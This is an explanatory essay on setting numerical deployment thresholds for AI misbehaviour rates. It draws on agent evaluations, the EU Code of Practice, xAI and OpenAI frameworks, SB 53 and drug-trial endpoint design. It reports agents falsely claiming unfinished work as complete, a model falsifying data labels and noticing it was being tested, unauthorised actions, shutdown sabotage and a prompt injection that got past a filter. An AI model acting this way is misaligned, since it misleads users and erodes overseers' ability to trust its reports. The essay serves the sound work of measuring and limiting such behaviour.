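# Turning measured AI misbehaviour rates into enforceable deployment thresholds

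## Misbehaviour rates and deployment thresholds

A deployment threshold on a misbehaviour rate permits a company to release an AI model only if the model misbehaves no more often than a set limit, such as one task in a hundred or one in a million. The misbehaviour can be lying to a user, cheating on a task or using a password without authorisation. Emissions law sets a similar limit for cars. A type of car that emits more nitrogen oxides per kilometre than the limit allows in the official test should not go on sale.

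The models in question are large language models, which increasingly work as agents. A person gives the agent a task, and it runs commands, edits files or searches the web for minutes or hours, then writes a short report of what it did. Often the person reads only the report.

### Why conduct comes as a rate

A simpler rule, that the model must never deceive a user, is hard to check because a language model can give different outputs for the same input. Testers can sometimes check such a rule for ordinary software, where the same input gives the same output every time. A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step, the model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it draws one at random according to those probabilities.

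An operator can turn off random sampling by setting a control called temperature to zero, so that the software always picks the most likely token, but the outputs still vary. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), engineers at the AI company Thinking Machines gave one model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, after which 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". The responses differed because the server's load varied. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch changes the order in which the machine adds numbers. Because the machine rounds as it adds, a different order can change which token ranks first when two are almost equally likely.

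An agent's run is thousands of tokens long, and each token affects the ones after it. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs of coding agents on a standard set of 500 software repairs. They found that runs on the same repair often diverged within the first few per cent of the text and ended up following different strategies. One agent solved 34.4% of the repairs on an average attempt. Over five attempts, it solved 52.9% at least once and 15.5% every time.

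Misbehaviour varies from run to run in the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that the model falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs when the testing organisation Apollo Research gave it a simulated research job. Someone who had tried the job a hundred times would probably have seen no falsification, and could have sincerely described the model as not falsifying data.

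Thinking Machines eliminated the variation at temperature zero by rewriting the code, which made all 1,000 answers identical but slowed the model down. Misbehaviour would still have to be measured as a rate, because users set different tasks. Each prompt has its own chance of producing the bad behaviour, which Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call its elicitation probability in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, and these chances differ enormously between prompts. An overall failure rate of one in 1,000 could mean that a model has a small chance of failing on every task, or that it always fails on one task in 1,000 and never on the others.

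A misbehaviour rate is the share of opportunities in which the model shows a defined failure, measured over a stated population of situations. The percentage has no fixed meaning unless both the failure and the population are specified.

### Propensity and capability

Much testing of AI models measures capability, or what a model can do when someone uses it fully or pushes it to perform a task. A misbehaviour rate measures propensity, or how often a model tends to behave in a given way when it could do otherwise. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, similarly describes capabilities as the tasks a model can complete and propensities as the behaviours it may show while completing them.

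Limits on capabilities and limits on misbehaviour rates are different kinds of rule, mainly because they require different evidence. One success is enough to prove a capability, so a tester checking whether a model can break into a well-defended network is right to give it good tools, hints and as many attempts as the budget allows. OpenAI classed Astra as having reached its "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability because the model, with the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That finding was enough to bring in stronger safeguards, regardless of how often Astra would do this unasked.

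A single failure is weak evidence of a model's misbehaviour rate, and a single clean run is even weaker. Testers who deliberately provoke a failure can show that it is possible, but not how often users will encounter it. The same system card includes a test of misleading statements in coding work, and OpenAI warns that it chose the tasks to provoke dishonesty, so the rates should not be expected to match those in ordinary use.

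A capability limit would be useless against some failures. Any model that can write "all tests pass" can write it when the tests have failed, so a rule can only limit how often this happens. There is little reason to expect the frequency to fall by itself as models improve, because general capability is largely decoupled from propensity to behave unsafely, according to *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of tests that puts agents under pressure to use harmful tools.

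*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) adds the complication that a propensity can be too weak as well as too strong. An agent that never declares a task finished would make no false claims of completion, but it would not be useful.

### A rule against false completion

An agent may sometimes report a task as finished when it is not. A rule could allow a company to deploy the agent only if this happens in fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks.

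OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) gives reporting unfinished work as complete as an example of the simple deceptions that make up the most common failures in present use. In one of the 20,574 real sessions analysed in *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026), a developer asked an agent to re-check a job item by item and confirm that the feature worked. The agent replied that ten out of ten tasks were in place and the whole chain was complete. The developer tried the feature and got an error, because the database lacked a column that the feature needed.

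Other cases are subtler. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that tried to fix some missing database tables. It changed the code and reported that the tables would now exist in time. But its routine discarded any block of database commands that began with a comment, and every block did, so the tables were still missing. The user found out by restarting the server.

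Yang and colleagues checked 435 reports from real sessions against the agents' own records and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 162 of them (37.24%). That count includes misread outputs and faulty technical explanations as well as false completion claims. But in a separate set of claims that agents had themselves retracted, 69.3% overstated success. The rate of false completion alone therefore seems very unlikely to be near one in a thousand, which makes the example rule demanding by current standards.

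The rule's threshold, the highest misbehaviour rate at which the company may deploy, is one in 1,000, which looks less demanding at scale. At that rate, a developer who hands over 20 tasks a day would go ten working weeks on average between false reports. A company whose agent handles 10 million tasks a day would send out 10,000 false reports a day, more than three and a half million a year. In the sessions that Yang and colleagues traced, putting things right after a user challenged a false claim took an average of 12.71 minutes of recorded machine time. At that average, correcting each day's 10,000 false reports would take about 2,100 hours, assuming users noticed them all.

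Setting a deployment threshold therefore means deciding how much failure to tolerate. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) compares the threshold to a speed limit. Driving at the limit is not safe for everyone, but society accepts the remaining accidents so that people can travel.

Nobody can observe the true rate directly, and a threshold alone does not determine when a tester should stop or what to conclude. The company or regulator also needs to set the number of runs (a run is one attempt by the model at one test situation), the number of failures allowed, and the confidence level the result must reach. Together with the threshold, these make up a decision rule.

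### What the rule leaves open

A threshold such as "fewer than 1 in 1,000 tasks" is incomplete unless it defines what counts as a failure and which tasks are included in the denominator. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve models on reviewing collections of files and used the tool logs to check which files each agent had opened. Grok-4.6 falsely claimed a complete review in 8 of 100 runs, compared with 36 for Claude Opus 5. In 54 further runs, Grok left files unopened without disclosing it, which Opus never did. If those omissions also count as failures, Grok's total rises to 62 while Opus's stays at 36, reversing their ranking. Across all the models, explicit false claims occurred in 35.9% of runs, but in 52.8% of the runs where the agent had skipped something.

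A person or program then has to judge each run. Smyth and colleagues graded leniently, crediting the agent with reading a file if it had seen a single line found only in that file. Automatic graders are getting better, but a limit as low as 1 in 1,000 requires them to be very accurate. If a grader wrongly flags 1 in 100 honest reports, it would raise about ten false alarms for every false completion by an agent at the threshold.

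The threshold and how sure the tester must be that a model meets it are separate choices. For instance, a model whose true rate is ten times the threshold could easily produce a hundred clean runs. Jones and colleagues point out that test sets usually hold hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models answer billions a day.

The choice of tasks can change the rate as much as the choice of model. In Apollo's research job, Astra produced 17 falsifications in 10,000 runs, but none in 20,000 when the prompt explained the harm inaccurate data would do. The model's instructions matter too. In OpenAI's tests of office work, GPT-5.6 Sol, Astra's predecessor, caused unintended outcomes such as unauthorised purchases in 18.8% of cases, and in 8.0% once it had a written policy on when to ask for approval. *Conformance as a Distribution* (deVadoss, 2026) concludes from similar considerations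 that a pass should apply to a deployment, meaning a fixed combination of model, prompts and tools used on a declared mix of tasks. However, the company that declares the mix has an incentive to choose tasks that rarely lead to misbehaviour.

A developer testing its own model has full access but also an interest in the result. Outside testers don't have that interest, but their access is often limited. Apollo, for example, had three days with a near-final version of Astra. It found that the model's reasoning mentioned being tested in 41.1% of samples at one setting, and judged that low misbehaviour rates under those conditions were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

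A threshold is enforceable only if the test result has consequences for deployment. In the scheme that deVadoss proposes, a pass expires after a set amount of use, or earlier if monitoring raises an alarm or the company changes the configuration. A fallback, such as human staff, then takes over the work.

### False passes and false fails

Any such rule will sometimes produce a false pass, approving a model whose true rate is above the threshold, or a false fail, rejecting a model whose true rate is acceptable. For example, an agent that makes a false report in 1 task in 500 may pass because it happened to make fewer in testing, or because the testers picked tasks that suit it. The company then deploys an agent that makes 20,000 false reports a day, believing that it makes fewer than 10,000.

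A false fail is a safe mistake only if what people use instead is no worse. OpenAI replayed 54,218 past internal coding tasks with both Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol, and had an automatic monitor flag actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra drew 34 serious flags (0.063%) and Sol drew 73 (0.135%). These figures are based on a monitor's judgements of one company's traffic, and OpenAI does not present them as rates for use outside the company. Taken at face value, they would put Astra under a limit of 1 in 1,000 for such actions and Sol over it. If a smaller test had barred Astra by chance, developers would probably have kept using Sol, which had about twice the rate of serious flags.

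For a given number of runs, allowing fewer failures in the test reduces false passes but increases false fails. Only more or better testing reduces both. The right balance depends on how much harm each error does. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) has the regulator state how many times worse it is to deploy an unsafe model than to delay a safe one; the higher that ratio, the more clean runs the model needs before release. The ratio might be modest where the risk is a false claim that a task is finished, and very large where it is the deletion of a hospital's records. The regulator should also consider the cost of the fallback that would replace the AI system. As deVadoss shows, a regulator who counts only failures will favour withdrawing the system whenever the fallback fails less often, however expensive the fallback is.

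## The thresholds that laws and companies use today

The European Union and California both leave that balance to the companies that build the models. Under each set of rules, a company writes down how it decides that a model is safe enough to release, and it chooses what to measure and where to set the limit. The published limits mostly concern capabilities, but in August 2025 xAI, which develops the Grok models, set a numerical limit on how often a model could lie in a public test. It removed that limit ten months later.

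### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that put the most advanced general-purpose AI models on the market. Following a voluntary code is one way to meet those duties. According to the European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, independent experts prepared the code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI have signed it, while xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

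Samwald, Bengio and colleagues wrote that chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. It covers systemic risks, which are large-scale harms specific to the most capable models. Every signatory must assess four of them: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks; large-scale cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, where people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

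Under Measure 4.1, a provider divides each risk into tiers and uses them to decide whether the risk is acceptable. The tiers must be measurable, and at least one must lie beyond what the model has reached. The provider must define them by capabilities, but they "may additionally incorporate model propensities". A limit on a misbehaviour rate is therefore optional and can only supplement a limit on capabilities. The provider may use other criteria where tiers do not suit a risk, but not for the four risks above. Loss of control depends on a model's tendency to try to evade its operators as well as its ability to do so, so it is odd that a provider can comply without limiting how often the model tries.

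Appendix 1.3.2 gives ten examples of propensities that can be sources of systemic risk:

- misalignment with human intent
- misalignment with human values
- using capabilities harmfully, for instance to manipulate or deceive
- hallucinating, producing misinformation or obscuring sources
- discriminatory bias
- unreliable performance
- lawlessness, or acting without reasonable regard to legal duties and other people's legal interests
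- "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to changes in its goals, or power-seeking
- colluding with other AI systems
- failing to coordinate with other AI systems, or coming into conflict with them

An agent that falsely reports that it has finished a task could fit at least three of these descriptions (deception, misinformation and unreliability), but the Code would cover it only if the false reports contributed to a systemic risk. The appendix gives no unit or frequency for any of the ten descriptions.

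When the provider applies its criteria, it must include a safety margin to allow for errors in its assessment. The model may become more capable after the test. The test may have failed to bring out what the model can do, or similar assessments may have proved inaccurate before. Users may also find ways around the safeguards. For example, a provider with a limit of 1 in 1,000 could release a model only if its measured rate was below 1 in 5,000. The Code requires the margin to be appropriate but lets the provider choose its size.

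Under Measure 4.2, the provider may go ahead with developing, releasing or using the model only if it has determined from the assessment that the risks are acceptable. Otherwise it must first make them acceptable, which can mean withholding the model, restricting access, or withdrawing or recalling a model already on the market. It must then add safeguards and assess the risks again. This is a duty to stop, but it depends on criteria that the provider wrote. The main check on those criteria is a report to the AI Office, the Commission body that assesses compliance. In the report, the provider justifies its decision and describes the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold.

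A threshold on a rate also needs a rule about evidence, and the Code's rule is demanding but unspecific. Appendix 3 requires tests to be accurate within the test setting, to be a usable guide to behaviour outside it, and to be reproducible. Samwald and colleagues suggest showing accuracy with large enough samples, measures of statistical significance and statistical power (the chance that a test detects a problem of a given size), and repeated runs under varied conditions. They give no sample size or confidence level, so a provider that ran a hundred tests and one that ran a million could both argue that their samples were large enough.

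The appendix also requires providers to use techniques that bring out the full range of a model's capabilities and propensities. This requirement suits measuring capabilities better than estimating misbehaviour rates. However, testers must also match how people are expected to use the model, including its tools, and a provider could base a rate estimate on that requirement.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model, unless it is similarly safe to or safer than one already assessed, or the provider has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The Code gives at least 20 business days as appropriate for most tests, while Apollo had three to test a near-final version of Astra.

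### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's *Risk Management Framework* (20 August 2025) makes deployment conditional on a "dishonesty rate of less than 1 out of 2 on MASK". MASK (Model Alignment between Statements and Knowledge) tests whether a model will contradict its own beliefs under pressure. The tester gives the model a reason to lie, for instance by having it act as press officer for a company with a faulty product. The tester then asks the model separately what it believes and compares the two answers.

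xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) explains the calculation. The dishonesty rate is the share of questions on which the model has consistent beliefs and explicitly contradicts them. A question on which the model has no consistent belief therefore counts in its favour, as does an evasive answer.

This was a limit on a misbehaviour rate, with a defined failure, a fixed set of situations and a number. It was not a full decision rule, because the passage that sets the limit includes no confidence level. The passage also does not explain the choice of one half. The limit is not comparable with the much lower figure of 1 in 1,000, because MASK puts pressure on the model to lie.

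For the same reason, it is hard to say what harm the limit would have prevented. xAI placed the limit under loss of control, reasoning that a propensity to deceive may increase that risk. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that MASK "has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment risk". The objection is strong, because a model that repeats a falsehood when its instructions call for it need not be inclined to deceive its developers about its own conduct. xAI also wrote that its models did not show high levels of concerning propensities in real-world settings, but gave no rate for those settings.

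A model exceeded the limit within six days. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025), dated 26 August, reported a dishonesty rate of 71.9%. xAI released the model anyway, reasoning that the result was not a serious concern because the model was meant for coding and was unlikely to be widely used as a general assistant. That judgement about risk may have been sensible, but the limit as worded had no exception for coding models, and the card does not mention the limit. xAI had also justified running its usual tests by saying that people could use the model for general chat.

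The next model's result depended on its settings. xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) describes a model that can skip its reasoning step to answer faster. Microsoft's catalogue entry, *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning*, lists the model's MASK score as 0.47 with reasoning, which is below the limit, and 0.63 without it, which is well above.

Grok 4.1 followed in November 2025, scoring 0.49 with reasoning and 0.46 without, against 0.43 for the older Grok 4. Both scores are below one half, but xAI's MASK test had only 1,000 questions. If those questions were a random sample of similar ones, a model with a true rate of one half would score 0.49 or lower more than a quarter of the time. Whether 0.49 counts as a pass therefore depends on how sure the tester has to be, which xAI had not specified.

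xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2025), which replaced the August document at the end of December, kept the limit in the same words. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) then reported a rate of 0.27 in April, on a "modified version" of MASK. The card does not describe the modification, and it compares the new score with the same 0.43 for Grok 4 that xAI had published before. xAI also released a mode in which several agents work together, but gave it no MASK score, because the test has to replace instructions on which those agents rely.

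The limit disappeared on 30 June 2026. xAI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (2026) still treats a propensity to deceive users as a concern and makes release conditional on acceptable risk, but it names no benchmark and sets no numerical limit on any behaviour. It refers to risk tiers without listing them, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The Code allows a company to publish only a summary of its framework while the AI Office sees the full version, so xAI may have numbers that the public cannot see.

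There was a case for changing the test, because the original could count an answer as a lie even when the model was obviously playing a role. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card*, which cites the June framework, uses a version called MASK-Rectified that corrects this. Grok 4.5 scored 0.67% on this version and Grok 4.6 scored 1.90%. A limit of one half would be meaningless at those levels, but xAI could have replaced it with a stricter one, such as 1 in 50, which both models would have met. Without any limit, the near-tripling of the rate from one model to the next has no set consequence.

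xAI had planned to add limits on other benchmarks, and repeated the plan in December, but it measured several propensities without ever limiting them. One was sycophancy, the tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. On one test of it, Grok 4 gave way in 7% of cases, while Grok 4.1 did so in 19% with reasoning and 23% without. Another was cooperation with misuse when the operator's instructions encourage it, which rose from 16% in Grok 4 to 32% in Grok 4.20. xAI attributed that rise to better instruction-following, the same improvement that it thought might explain the fall in dishonesty. A company that limits only one rate can therefore meet its limit with a change that makes another rate worse.

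The 2025 frameworks set one other numerical limit, which required a model to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. In tests, the filter that screens such questions for Grok 4.1 let through 3% of the biology questions, but 20% when the tester added a prompt injection (text designed to override the system's instructions). The model might still have refused the questions that got through, so these are not answer rates. The difference between them still shows that such a limit has to specify whether the tester may attack the system.

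### OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI has published many misbehaviour rates, but its rules for release mainly concern capabilities. The company wrote OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both the EU Code and Californian law. For loss of control, the framework has three tiers:

- In the first, a model completes complex tasks but falls short of expert humans, and it deceives only in narrow situations where testers prompt it heavily.
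- In the second, it roughly matches an expert on long projects and is able to evade detection reliably, even when a monitor reads its chain of thought, the reasoning that it writes out as it works.
- In the third, it outperforms the best experts on most complex projects, and monitoring cannot reliably detect or rule out that it is evading human control.

OpenAI describes these tiers as exploratory, except where they concern AI systems improving themselves.

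The tiers mostly describe what a model can do. A model that could evade its monitors but did so in one task in a million would fall into the same tier as a model that did so in one task in ten. There is a good argument for this approach, because a model able to evade monitoring could also hide its misbehaviour from the people measuring the rate, and a low measured rate would then mean little. But the argument applies only to models with that ability. Measured rates are more trustworthy for less capable models, and OpenAI's tiers don't use them.

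Propensity can still affect a release, because OpenAI decides whether a model has reached a tier through "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". If the remaining risk is too high, the company does not deploy the model without further safeguards. But the framework does not set a misbehaviour rate that counts as too high, so readers cannot use it to tell whether Astra's 34 serious flags in 54,218 replayed coding tasks were acceptable, or what OpenAI would have done if there had been 340.

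OpenAI has treated models as having crossed a capability threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence. This part of its practice would carry over well to misbehaviour rates. A model would count as over the limit until testing showed, with enough confidence, that it was under.

Anthropic's policy also states its thresholds in words, according to the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that grades AI companies on safety. The reviewers praised Anthropic's tests for scheming and misalignment, but recommended that the company replace these thresholds with quantitative ones tied to risk. They also urged it to restore the commitments to pause that version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy weakened. The two recommendations are linked, because a quantitative threshold has little force unless the company has committed to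 stopping when a model exceeds it.

Google DeepMind published the third version of its framework in September 2025. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) describes the new version as covering more risks and refining how the company assesses them. The Future of Life Institute found that the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds, genuinely independent audits and clear authority over decisions.

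### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, does contain numbers, but they measure the size of a harm. The December 2025 framework from xAI quotes the law's definition of a catastrophic risk. It is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage or loss of property, in a single incident. The model must also have done one of three things:

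- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out, without meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evaded the control of its developer or user

The second and third of these concern the model's own conduct, so the law clearly covers propensity to some extent. But its definition does not cover frequent small failures. Suppose each of the 10,000 false reports a day in the earlier example cost a user $300. The total would pass $1 billion within a year, but no single incident would come close to that figure.

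*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report published in November, describes the reasoning behind SB 53. Policymakers risk locking in ineffective rules if they act early and leaving the public exposed to serious harm if they wait. The law therefore aims to produce evidence first. It relies on companies to design their own risk practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and empowers government bodies to check their claims. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

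Several choices about how to implement the law are still open, including how detailed a company's framework should be. The level of detail affects whether a framework includes a numerical limit on misbehaviour rates. xAI said that its December framework, which sets a numerical limit on dishonesty, complied with SB 53. OpenAI's framework, written to meet the same law, has no such limit. Companies evidently believe that a numerical limit is optional.

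A regulator can only verify a claim that a company has made. While xAI's limit stood, anyone could compare a score of 71.9% with the limit of 50% and see that the model had failed, however arbitrary the limit was. If a company promises only to exercise overall judgement, an outside body can check that the company followed its procedure, but will struggle to show that it reached the wrong answer. Singer and colleagues argue that California needs to strengthen its ability to evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Better evaluation would help most if companies' frameworks contained definite claims to check.

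The main rules compare as follows.

| Rule | Quantity limited | Number | Who sets it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Systemic risk, in tiers based on capabilities; propensities optional | None | The provider | The provider and, in most cases, outside evaluators; the AI Office receives a report |
| xAI, August and December 2025 | Dishonest answers on MASK | Below 1 in 2 | xAI | xAI |
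| xAI, August and December 2025 | Answers to restricted biology and chemistry questions | Below 1 in 20 | xAI | xAI |
| xAI, from 30 June 2026 | Systemic risk, by unlisted tiers and overall judgement | None published | xAI | xAI |
| OpenAI, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Systemic risk, in tiers based mainly on capabilities | No misbehaviour rate | OpenAI | OpenAI, with some outside evaluation |
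| Anthropic, as the Future of Life Institute describes it | Risk, by qualitative thresholds | Quantitative thresholds recommended | Anthropic | Anthropic, with a commitment to outside audits |
| California's SB 53 | Catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in one incident | The legislature defines the harm; companies design the safeguards | Government bodies verify companies' claims |

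## Defining a countable failure, as drug trials do

The EU Code lists deception as a possible source of systemic risk, but a tester cannot count deception until someone decides which events qualify. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with "effective". A heart drug might lengthen life, prevent heart attacks, ease chest pain or lower blood pressure, and a company that measured all four could advertise whichever result was best.

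### One outcome, fixed in advance

To prevent this, trial designers choose a primary endpoint, the outcome on which they will judge the drug, before they see any results. Since about 2000, researchers running large trials in the United States have also had to register them in advance on the public website ClinicalTrials.gov, where anyone can compare the declared outcome with the one they later report.

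Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, reviewed 55 large trials of drugs or dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the primary outcome, compared with only 2 of the 25 published later (8%).

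This was a before-and-after comparison, so something else may have caused part of the drop. Ordinary heart care improved over those decades, for example, which left new drugs less room to help. But registration was more strongly associated with the drop than any other factor Kaplan and Irvin tested. Publication bias did not explain the drop, according to the BMJ (2015), since researchers had published 88% of the trials. The most likely explanation is that researchers who had not committed to an outcome in advance could choose a flattering one afterwards.

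AI developers can still choose their endpoint after seeing the results. In Smyth and colleagues' file-review test, a company could make either Grok 4.6 or Claude Opus 5 the winner by choosing whether to count undisclosed omissions. A threshold rule should therefore fix its endpoint before the first run, in a public record that the company cannot quietly edit.

### The attributes of an estimand

An endpoint does not fully specify what a trial measures. Two trials can both use "death within a year" and still differ in how they handle patients who stopped taking the drug in their analysis. The International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), which brings together drug regulators and companies, addressed this in a guideline that the US Food and Drug Administration issued as *E9(R1) Statistical Principles for Clinical Trials* (2021). It calls for trial designers to write down an estimand, a precise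 description of the quantity the trial is meant to estimate. An estimand has five attributes, and each has a counterpart in a rule against false completion.

| Attribute | In a drug trial | In a rule against false completion |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | The drug, its dose and any treatment alongside it | One version of the model, with its instructions, tools and reasoning setting |
| Population | The patients whom the question concerns | The tasks that users will give the agent, in a stated mix |
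| Variable, or endpoint | The outcome recorded for each patient | Whether the final report calls the task finished when a check shows that it is not |
| Intercurrent events | Events after treatment starts that change the meaning of a measurement or make it impossible | Refusals, time-outs, interruptions by the user, broken tools |
| Population-level summary | The difference between two groups in the share of patients who die | The share of tasks that end in a false completion |

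An estimand in a drug trial usually describes a comparison, but a deployment threshold needs only one rate. The estimand framework still fits, because FDA also applies it to trials in which every patient receives the drug. A rule that compared a new model with the old one would also need a non-inferiority margin, a limit on how much worse the new model may be.

Intercurrent events are the easiest attribute to forget. In a drug trial, these include a patient stopping the treatment, starting another medicine or dying. If surgeons amputate a patient's foot during a trial of treatments for diabetic foot ulcers, researchers can no longer record that foot's symptoms. The FDA advises against treating such events as a nuisance, because they will also happen in ordinary practice. Trial designers have to decide in advance what each one means for the result.

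Suppose an agent receives 1,000 tasks. It refuses 300, runs out of time on 100 without sending a report, and makes 6 false completion claims on the remaining 600. At least three answers are defensible:

- Counting every task, whatever happened to it, gives a rate of 0.6%.
- Counting only the tasks on which the agent reported gives 1%.
- Treating a time-out as a failure in its own right gives 10.6%.

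Drug trials use versions of all three. None is correct in general, but a company that can choose among them after the test can change its reported rate more than tenfold without changing the model.

In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) decided separately for each of eight kinds of misbehaviour whether to count refusals in the denominator. When a user asks for dangerous information, a refusal is the right response, so they count it. When they test whether the model will deny a fact, a refusal leaves nothing to compare with the truth, so they remove it. xAI kept evasive answers in the denominator on MASK, so a model could lower its dishonesty rate by dodging questions. Removing refusals prevents this, but a model that refuses the hard tasks is then judged only on the easy ones. The safest course is to publish the refusal rate beside the misbehaviour rate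 and set limits on both.

ECA's *ICH E9 Addendum adopted* explains that trial designers can change an estimand only by amending the trial's protocol. A similar requirement would have obliged xAI to describe its "modified version" of MASK.

### Surrogate endpoints

Counting deaths takes years and thousands of patients. Many trials therefore use a surrogate endpoint, an easier measurement that ought to predict the outcome that matters, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. The best-known failure of a surrogate came in the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST). People with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly, and in the 1980s doctors widely prescribed drugs to suppress the extra beats.

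The CAST investigators first gave each patient drugs until they found one that worked on the heartbeat, then randomly assigned these patients to continue with that drug or take a placebo. The drug had therefore already succeeded on the surrogate in everyone they compared. Echt and colleagues reported the results for two of the drugs in *Mortality and Morbidity in Patients Receiving Encainide, Flecainide, or Placebo* (1991). After ten months on average, 63 of the 755 patients taking a drug had died, compared with 26 of the 743 taking the placebo.

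Most tests of AI behaviour are surrogates to some degree, but some are much closer to the harm than others. A false completion in a test is the same event as a false completion in use, except that no user relies on it. Deleting files in a simulated company is similarly close. A lie told while playing a press officer is further away, and a model's statement about what it would do if someone tried to shut it down is further still.

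In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) reviewed research on human-like misbehaviour in AI and found several surrogates that may not measure what their names suggest. Deception tests built on role-play, such as MASK, do not clearly distinguish deception from following instructions. Some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism, which looked like self-preservation, but later work traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and an incentive to finish the task.

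Gupta and colleagues also tested two probes, programs that read a model's internal activity and raise an alarm when it looks deceptive. They gave the probes harmless falsehoods, namely sarcasm, a game of "Wrong Answers Only" and an actor rehearsing a character's lie. The probes raised false alarms 87% to 100% of the time in these cases, so a limit on the alarm rate would mainly have restricted play-acting.

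A surrogate can also look good while the harm grows, as in CAST. Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion*, gave four small open models further training on sensible advice about topics such as animal breeding, where selecting by sex is normal. When the models were asked about fairness between men and women, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.6–3.4% before the training to 29.2–51.1% after it. On eight general questions that researchers often use to detect misalignment, the retrained models never exceeded 1.8%, so a 2% limit on those questions would have passed all four.

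Domingues and colleagues found that, across 104 retrained models, scores on the eight general questions tracked the overall amount of misbehaviour well, with a rank correlation of 0.84. But the scores explained only 28% of the variation in deception, compared with 79% for hostility to humans. A surrogate may therefore be adequate for one harm and poor for another, so a regulator should ask for evidence about the particular harm the rule is meant to limit.

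False completion needs little of this evidence, which is a good reason to start with it. Loss of control is harder to test because nobody can wait for the real outcome. Any test has to use a surrogate, so a pass justifies a weaker claim.

### A definition that two graders apply alike

Calling an agent deceptive normally implies that it intended to mislead. As Gupta and colleagues point out, intention is hard to define even for people, because it depends on goals, beliefs and what someone would have done in other circumstances. The same false statement from a model could result from a misread instruction, role-play, a trained habit of finishing tasks or a real internal goal. Graders deciding between these causes will disagree.

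A threshold rule can avoid the question by counting only what the record shows. For example, a run could count as a false completion if all of these hold:

- The final report states that the agent has met a requirement of the task.
- A check chosen before the run shows that it has not.
- The report does not disclose the gap or say that the point is unverified.

This definition includes honest mistakes. The agent that reported repairing the missing database tables would fail, although nothing suggests that it had evidence against its claim. Users lose the same time whether the agent is mistaken or deceptive, so a rule meant to protect them should probably count such cases. A rule aimed more narrowly at deception could also require that the run's log already contained evidence against the claim, such as a failed test. Graders can check that too without guessing at motives.

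Wording still leaves room for disagreement, for example over whether "this should now work" states that the agent has met a requirement. In *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone*, Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) used a procedure that would suit this problem, although they were classifying benchmarks rather than runs. They wrote the definitions first and had two outside coders try them on two cases. The trial showed that two boundaries were unclear, so they tightened the wording before the coders continued. The coders then agreed on 92% of 88 judgements.

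That percentage would mean little for a rare failure. If a model fails in 1 run in 1,000, a grader who never flags anything agrees with a perfect grader 99.9% of the time. Researchers therefore often report Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when graders agree no more often than they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. The two coders' kappa was 0.85 overall, but only 0.58 on whether a benchmark measured a skill deliberately or incidentally. Distinctions like this need the most worked examples.

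Graders can also agree with each other and be wrong. Domingues and colleagues used two language models as graders, and the mean kappa between them was 0.80. Each model's kappa with a person's labels was only about 0.6, and on deception the two kappas were 0.44 and 0.36. The deception figures are rough, since they rest on one person's judgement of a few dozen responses at most, but they suggest that deception is among the harder behaviours to grade.

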